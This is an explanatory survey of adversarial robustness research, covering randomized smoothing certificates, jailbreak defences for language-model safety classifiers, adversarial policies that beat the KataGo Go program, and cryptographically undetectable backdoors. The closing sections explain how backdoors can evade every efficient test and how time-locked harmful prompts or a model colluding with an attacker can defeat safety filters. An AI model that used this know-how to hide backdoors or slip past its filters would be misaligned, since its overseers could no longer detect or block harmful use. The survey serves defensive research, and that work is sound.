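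In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level σ vary between images. One smoothed model sets σ, and a second labels the image using that σ. The proof still works if σ stays the same throughout the certified region, so they certify both σ and the label and keep the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet they report gains of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent over earlier work at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing.

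*DensePure* still ranks first, with 67.0 per cent at radius 1.0, in a May 2026 comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method, which came third, does not use smoothing. It needs a limit on how much a network can magnify a small change to the image, and the researchers estimate this limit instead of proving it. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius will be too large.

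| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best specially trained networks in the 2022 comparison by Carlini and colleagues | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | – | 67.0% | 42.2% | – |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026 | – | 45.7% | 31.1% | – |

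Researchers usually pick the best σ separately for each radius, so a single smoothed classifier may not reach all the figures in its row.

### What a proof costs

One drawback is that the added noise lowers ordinary accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6 per cent of ImageNet images correctly on its own. This falls to 82.8 per cent with the noise needed for the result at radius 0.5, and to 60.0 per cent with the noise needed for radius 2.0.

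Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured about 26 minutes per image for the single-pass diffusion method and 36 minutes for *DensePure*.

Certified accuracy is also usually well below accuracy under attack. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 73.71 per cent accuracy against attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. If all 3,072 values change by 8 levels, the ℓ2 size of the change is 1.74, so a smoothing certificate would need at least that radius to cover every such attack. None of the methods that Carlini and colleagues compared in 2022 certified 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, even at the smaller radius of 1.0. The gap is therefore more than 33 points, although the two figures come from different networks and different years.

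*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with robustness under attack for the same smoothed model, which detects malicious network traffic. Robustness under attack was higher in every test, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious bound based on only 200 samples. But the attackers designed their inputs on a different model, and such attacks are often weak. Better attacks might lower the measured robustness and close part of the gap.

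### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A company that certified g but deployed f, the network inside it, to save computation would have no guarantee.

No one can run the smoothed classifier g exactly either, since that would take infinitely many noisy copies of the image. To make a prediction, Cohen and colleagues take a vote among a smaller number of copies, and the system abstains if the result is too close. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. The certificate guarantees only that g's majority label stays the same within the certified radius, so an attacker who stays just inside that radius can still bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain much more often.

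Certificates also have an error probability. At 0.001 per certificate, up to one in 1,000 attempts could, on average, produce a false certificate. The error comes from the random noise rather than the choice of image, so an attacker can't exploit it by searching for an unlucky image. However, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a fresh draw of the noise each time.

### Other norms in high dimensions

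The certified region is a ball in the ℓ2 norm, while many threat models use the ℓ∞ norm. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet photograph by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, certifying that radius would require noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, which would obscure almost all of the picture.

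A different kind of noise can't solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a lower bound for every noise distribution that gives a guarantee for all base classifiers. In an image with d values, the average squared noise on 99 per cent of the values must be at least proportional to

d^(1 − 2/p) · ε²,

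where ε is the radius in the ℓp norm (p here is the type of norm, not the vote share). For ℓ2 the exponent is zero, so the bound does not grow with the size of the image. For ℓ∞ the exponent is one, so an image with four times as many pixels needs at least twice as much noise per pixel for the same ε. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and shows that the bell curve is close to the best choice for all norms with p above 2. These results leave room for methods that use more information about the base classifier than its votes.

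High resolution is less of a problem for ℓ2. Cohen and colleagues point out that a large picture remains recognisable under noise that would ruin a small one, so σ can grow with the resolution. For bell-curve noise, one upper bound on the certified radius is about 5σ at any resolution. The bound multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and the ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound to argue that ℓ2 certificates also suffer at high resolution, but the growth of the ball roughly cancels the 1/√d.

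### When the right answer changes inside the certified region

A certificate shows that the label stays the same near an image, but not that the label is correct. A smoothed classifier that mistakes a wolf for a husky may still get a large certified radius for "husky". Certified accuracy excludes such errors because researchers know the true labels of test images, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't know the true labels of new images.

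Even if the original label is right, a change within the certified region may turn the picture into something else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) produced such changes for MNIST digits in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. For an image of, say, an 8, they looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then altered the 8 to look more like that digit while staying within the permitted limit. People saw a different digit in 55 per cent of the altered images when a limited number of pixels could change by any amount, and in 21 per cent when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white.

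In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), largely the same team tested a network with a certificate guaranteeing 87 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.4 in ℓ∞. They made 100 altered images automatically and 50 by hand, all within that limit, and asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new digit. The success rate was 37 per cent for the automatic images and 88 per cent for the handmade ones.

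The certified network kept the original label for 96 per cent of the automatic images, as expected from the proof. But it agreed with people's labels for only 63 per cent of those images, and for 12 per cent of the handmade ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Tramèr and colleagues found no error in the proof. The proof defines an answer as correct if it matches the original label, but changes within this ε often make that label wrong.

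Undefended networks did better on these images. When people saw a new digit in an automatically generated image at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with them 51 per cent of the time. A defended network that kept 60 per cent accuracy under conventional attacks at the same ε agreed only 8 per cent of the time. Adversarial training with a larger ε also reduced agreement. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but at large ε the resulting networks still did worse than the undefended one.

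A smaller ε avoids the most obvious cases, but no single value works perfectly, because the distance between two images in pixels does not match the difference people see. A small change can turn a 3 into a 5, while a much larger change to the background can leave it a 3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a measure would let one label any image correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

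These experiments used MNIST, where certified regions are large, and the certified network did not use smoothing. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, far larger than the radii of up to 3 in the table above. They expect the problem to arise in any photo dataset that contains small objects, because a small change can cover one up.

### Certificates for language models

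A certificate for a chatbot needs a threat model for text. Researchers have mostly assumed a limit on how many tokens or characters an attacker may add or change, and have certified a safety classifier's verdict of "harmful" or "safe".

Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, defends against attackers who append text to a harmful request to get it past the safeguards. The system checks the full prompt with a safety classifier, then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a fixed number. If the classifier judges any version harmful, the system rejects the prompt. When an attacker adds no more than that number of tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt if the classifier would have caught the request on its own.

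This guarantee needs no sampling, and 20 added tokens require only 21 checks. But if the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere, a prompt of 60 tokens has 36,051 versions to check. Each check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee also doesn't cover a request that the classifier wouldn't recognise as harmful even without the added tokens, such as one the attacker has completely reworded.

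*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses a form of smoothing to certify against changed tokens. It repeatedly selects some of the prompt's meaningful tokens at random, classifies each selection as harmful or not, and takes a majority vote. Suppose a prompt has 50 such tokens, each selection keeps 10, and the attacker changes 3. About 50.4 per cent of selections then contain no changed token. If the original verdict had more than 99.6 per cent of the vote, it would keep its majority even if all the remaining selections switched. With four changed tokens, more than half of the selections could switch, so no certificate is possible. Keeping fewer tokens would allow more changes, but the classifier would have less text to judge.

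Sampling large models takes a lot of compute. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which certifies models that take both images and text, describes the usual tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input as impractical at that scale. At one second per sample, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours.

SmoothLLM, another defence against jailbreaks, needs far fewer samples because its certificate assumes something about the attack. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the replies. According to the certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), if each altered copy stops the attack with probability a, the defence holds with probability

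Σ C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N − t), added up from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and a = 0.8, this comes to 99.4 per cent.

The calculation of a depends on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. In tests with two well-known attack methods, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only a minimum probability that such an attack fails, and estimates it from the tests. This is more realistic, but the bound applies only to attacks that behave like the ones tested. If a new attack survives the changes more often, so that a falls to 0.4, the same ten copies stop it only 37 per cent of the time.

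## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A game-playing program with an excellent record, like a certificate based on tested attacks, can fail against an opponent that behaves differently from those it has faced. KataGo is a clear example. In 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. That year, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although the opponent itself lost to amateurs.

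### How KataGo learned to play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, which also rules out draws.

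KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, uses a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo searches possible continuations, using the network to choose which to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

KataGo trains by playing against itself. After each batch of games, the network learns to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred. The search then starts from better guesses, which improves the next batch. The version the researchers attacked had trained on about 57 million games. They estimated that it played like a weak professional without search and better than any human when the search used more than 128 visits.

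In practice, self-play trains a program against a copy of itself, which has the same blind spots and so may not expose them. Self-play looks like a good way to achieve robustness because the opponent always plays to win and is always as strong as the program, and idealised versions provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### What counts as a failure

Go has exact rules that determine who won, so testing a Go program doesn't require the judgments that testing other systems can, such as whether a chatbot's reply was harmful or whether an altered image of a 3 still looks like a 3.

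No Go program can be unbeatable as both colours. The game has no draws, and a rule against repeating positions means that every game must end, so one colour can always force a win. A program playing the other colour will lose to a perfect opponent, however good it is.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore use more practical standards. One is whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could reliably have avoided the loss. Another is how much computation an attacker needs to train a winning opponent. Experiments can only give an upper limit on this amount, since an attack that needs less computation may exist.

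### Training an opponent for one program

The 2022 attack comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and it could make only legal moves. KataGo did not learn during the attack.

They trained the attacking program, or adversary, much as Wu trains KataGo, with three changes:

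- It played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- Its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so it planned for the moves KataGo was likely to make, even if they were bad.
- It started with random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while behind. On average, KataGo's network predicted a 135-point win just before KataGo lost by 86 points.

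One objection is that human players would probably have removed the adversary's stray stones as dead and declared KataGo the winner. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. They then modified KataGo to prevent it from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified version.

They trained a second adversary against this modified version, and its wins were indisputable. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (days of running one graphics processor), or 14 per cent of their estimate for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training took more computation, which lowers the share to 10 per cent.

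The second adversary is a poor Go player, so it did not beat KataGo by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. On the online server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### The ring-shaped group

The second adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones:

1. It places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
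2. It gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. Someone who has played for a few months might see this. But KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

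Wu suggested that the network passes information from point to point around the ring without detecting when it has returned to the start. It would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe. Nobody has confirmed this mechanism, but the ring shape clearly matters. When Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break the ring, without changing which groups could be captured, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently.

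Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

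### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attack, which won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and the attack's win rate fell to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring attack, which won 75 per cent. They started from an existing adversary and used 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then.

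The researchers tried to defend KataGo by automating the contest between it and its attackers. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it trained against, but the adversary from the ninth round still beat the final version in most games.

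The vulnerable programs all appeared to use convolutional networks, which build up their evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. A commenter on the researchers' post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* suspected that this design caused the weakness, and that patching one exploit at a time only moved the weakness around, "like squeezing a balloon". Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly. It beat professionals in two games out of three, but a retrained adversary won 78 per cent of games against it.

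| Defended program | Win rate of an earlier attack | Win rate of a new attack | New attack against more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | – | 78% (65,536 visits) |

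The transformer experiment shows that the weakness can occur without convolution. On an 11 × 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position that Black should win, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

### Why the weakness kept coming back

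The new ring attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the same defence works against all of them. The networks learned to handle the variations in their training games but did not reliably handle new ones.

More variations might help, but finding them takes far more compute than finding adversarial images. In the nine-round experiment, each round of attack took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, while each round of defence took between 8 and 85. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and recommend looking for ways to find attacks with less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations an agent handles badly and does not train an adversary to find them.

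Ordinary self-play doesn't solve the problem either. If both copies of a program wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the mistake seldom leads to a loss during training. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness. They found that their transformer and a convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original ring attack as they became stronger during training.

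Even a complete fix for rings would have left other weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary from an early starting point that didn't yet use rings, and it found what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to recapture. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. The adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Wu then added these positions to the training as well, and the same adversary won none of 200 games.

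### Whether more search closes the gap

More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to the original ring attack, and with unlimited search it would never make a mistake. The attack won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at a million and still 72 per cent at 10 million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 per cent. At that level, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

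Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a correct move. It chose a losing move in all five.

Some attacks do fail when the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues trained two further adversaries against the final nine-round version. These adversaries won 81 and 91 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent when it used 4,096. A tester who tried only these two could have concluded that a few thousand visits were enough. But the ninth-round adversary, which had also trained against at most 512 visits, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536.

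### Whether such positions matter in ordinary play

Large rings are very rare in normal games. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a strong practice partner.

A Go program's record against ordinary opponents doesn't show how often it would lose to an opponent that can choose the position. Suppose KataGo had won a million games in a row against randomly chosen professionals. By the rule of three, we could be 95 per cent confident that its chance of losing to the next one was below about 3 in a million. The adversary would still win 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, because it doesn't play like a professional.

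### Whether Go tells us about other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else, because the program plays far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well against attackers doesn't conflict with playing well in general. They expect that if simple defences fail in Go, robustness will be harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks.

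Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other training methods, such as those that maintain a population of different opponents, may leave fewer blind spots than self-play. The attackers also had unlimited practice against a program that never changed, whereas the operator of a real system could update it during an attack. The results therefore show that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance, but we can't infer from them how exploitable any other system is.

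A similar weakness appears in models that learn a board game by predicting the next move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used adversarial move sequences to make such models predict illegal moves. The models might have lost track of the board, so the researchers checked with a probe, a small add-on that reads the board position from a model's internal values. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and training data, most of the predicted moves were illegal even on the board that the probe read.

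## Hidden backdoors that no efficient test can find

Nobody planted the ring weakness in KataGo, and researchers found it with a fraction of the computation used to train the program. A dishonest trainer can hide a weakness far better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a trainer can make a model vulnerable on every input without any efficient test revealing it.

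### What counts as a backdoor, and as detecting one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that lets whoever trained a model change its output on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company may hold a secret key for altering any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

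The dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that h̃ classifies the opposite way. If h̃ classified x correctly, x′ is an adversarial example.

Let h be a classifier from honest training. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

| Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h̃] |

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. The difference is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every number c. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that only send inputs and see outputs, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that read all the weights.

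### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

A digital signature scheme has a private key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can forge a signature on a new message, even when given many signed messages.

In the first construction, the backdoored model gives the same output as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding any input on which they differ would mean forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind exists for every training procedure, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

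Random testing cannot realistically find the backdoor. In a simplified version without signatures, any given input activates it by accident with probability 2^−n, and the paper suggests setting n to 2,048. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 10^617 random inputs without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 2^−2,048.

Reading the weights doesn't help a tester find a failing input either. It may reveal that a backdoor exists, because the model must contain something that checks signatures, and this construction does not try to hide it. But without the key, even someone who has seen many altered inputs cannot make a new one.

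### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

The white-box theorems cover a much narrower class of models, namely two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer on data. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers.

For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption. For the other kind, which uses ReLUs, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data. If someone finds a fast algorithm for either problem, the proof for that kind of network will no longer guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

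Under these assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish an honest network from a backdoored one, even with access to all the weights and training data. A client could demand proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored network. To prevent this, the client would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from. One drawback for the trainer is that anyone who sees how a single input was altered can activate the backdoor on any other input.

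### A model that only looks robust

Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if an undetectable backdoor exists for this method, there is also a classifier for which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. They call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

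In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the second classifier has an adversarial risk of 1. If the ideal classifier is also perfectly accurate, the second classifier's risk will be close to 0 when measured with any efficient attack. Its obscurity is then almost 1, the maximum, and better attacks won't reduce it unless they break the cryptography.

White-box undetectability also limits which networks can be proved robust. An efficient and sound verifier that could certify the honest networks against changes as large as the backdoor needs would fail to certify the backdoored ones, and that difference would expose the backdoor. So if a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, no such verifier can exist for those networks. This also means that a trainer cannot hide such a backdoor in a kind of network that an efficient and sound verifier can usually certify against changes that large. A valid certificate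 for a particular network holds no matter who trained it.

The robustness argument is weaker for the lattice-based construction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. Honest networks of this type must therefore have such examples too, or searching for them would distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it adds little to the vulnerability that honest networks already have.

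### Deeper networks

The theorems assume a trainer who plants a backdoor deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces these backdoors. They also do not establish whether the white-box result extends to the networks people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 constructions cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested them on a real architecture.

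Later work extended hidden backdoors to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This technique is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in this construction even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated programs, which makes them unlike any model a developer would normally train.

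Their own theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values to m, whose remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. In these networks, the backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a different input with an unusually similar output. Jacobsen and colleagues produced this kind of failure when they altered pictures of handwritten digits without changing the model's label.

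No test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing time. If the network's first layer compresses n values to m, a test's chance of flagging a backdoored network exceeds its chance of flagging an honestly trained one by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 values to 100, that is about 10 percentage points. The trainer can bring the two outputs closer together than anyone else can, by a factor that grows roughly as 2^(n/m). In this example the factor is 2^100, ignoring much smaller corrections.

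Honest networks in this class also contain such pairs of inputs, a weakness that nobody planted, but under lattice assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them, and so no feasible attack will expose them. This is the kind of hardness result that Mądry and colleagues found missing in 2017, though it covers only this weakness in this class of networks.

Backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting the training data may be easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that existing statistical defences would expose them, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues for the position in its title.

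### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that provably neutralise backdoors in some settings. It compares them to handwashing, which people do without first checking for germs and which does no harm if there are none.

The methods build on an idea from the 1980s for correcting a faulty program without learning which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose that a program for addition and subtraction modulo some number is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate (x + u) + (y − u). The program gets all three operations right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with 201 different values of u and takes the most common answer, that answer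 will be wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to a model that predicts a number, where the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get an answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x* and runs the model on those instead. Each point, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The model must be accurate on nearly all such inputs, or the client would have noticed in testing. The defender draws a line through the two answers, extends it to x* to get an estimate, repeats the process, and takes the median estimate. The defender never uses the model's answer at x*, so a trainer gains nothing by corrupting it.

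The number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of input values, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled examples. But extending the line magnifies errors. With 1,000 input values, to guarantee answers accurate to within one unit, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within one 20,000th of a unit on most inputs. Similar methods work for polynomials, with larger losses of accuracy, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender can recover an entire clean model.

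These guarantees assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the client can check with a few random samples. But they require the true answers to follow a simple known pattern and the inputs to come from a known distribution. Nobody has shown that photographs or conversations meet these conditions, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

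Two more familiar remedies have serious gaps. One is to train the suspect model a little further and hope that this disrupts the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent cannot change at all. (A client whose extra training had no effect whatsoever would have reason to be suspicious.)

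The other is randomized smoothing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input blocks every backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the trainer can also target a particular input by corrupting the model's answers everywhere around it. The noisy copies would then agree on the wrong label, and smoothing would certify that label as stable.

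### Catching the trigger when somebody uses it

A defender might also wait until somebody uses the backdoor, and try to recognise the input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
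3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, or see it before choosing f, hiding the backdoor would be too easy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the attacker can choose the input but has no control over the true answers.

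With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender learns many new functions, each from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers. Most of these samples contain no altered answers, so a majority vote of the new functions usually gives the honest label for the trigger. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the defender reports a backdoor.

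With limited computing time, the same strategy works for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against the class of all reasonably small logic circuits.

Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree leads an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single bit, to a leaf that gives its label. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. Only one input in 2^k reaches a given leaf that is k questions deep, so a random input goes deeper than 20 questions at most 0.05 per cent of the time. If the honest tree and the backdoored tree both label the trigger within 20 questions, they must disagree on at least one input in 2^40 (about one in a trillion), because every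 input with the same answers to those 40 questions gets the same two labels. A backdoor that affects a smaller share of inputs than this will therefore almost always send the trigger deeper than 20 questions, so the defender only has to run the tree once and check the depth.

Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how such networks reach their answers. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer who trained the network has the training data and a record of the training process, which might make detection possible.

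### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers can also leave a language model unchanged and put a filter in front of it, as they do with safety classifiers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models no such filter can work.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly, but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation, even by using many machines at once. If a harmful request is locked in this way and disguised as an innocent prompt, a model with enough computing time can open it, but a much faster filter cannot detect it. Under this assumption, they proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter significantly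 faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

Slower filters also fail if the model helps the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter works, assuming that one-way functions exist. If the model instead has a public key that is also available to the filter, the same holds, assuming that public-key encryption exists. Another theorem extends the main result to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

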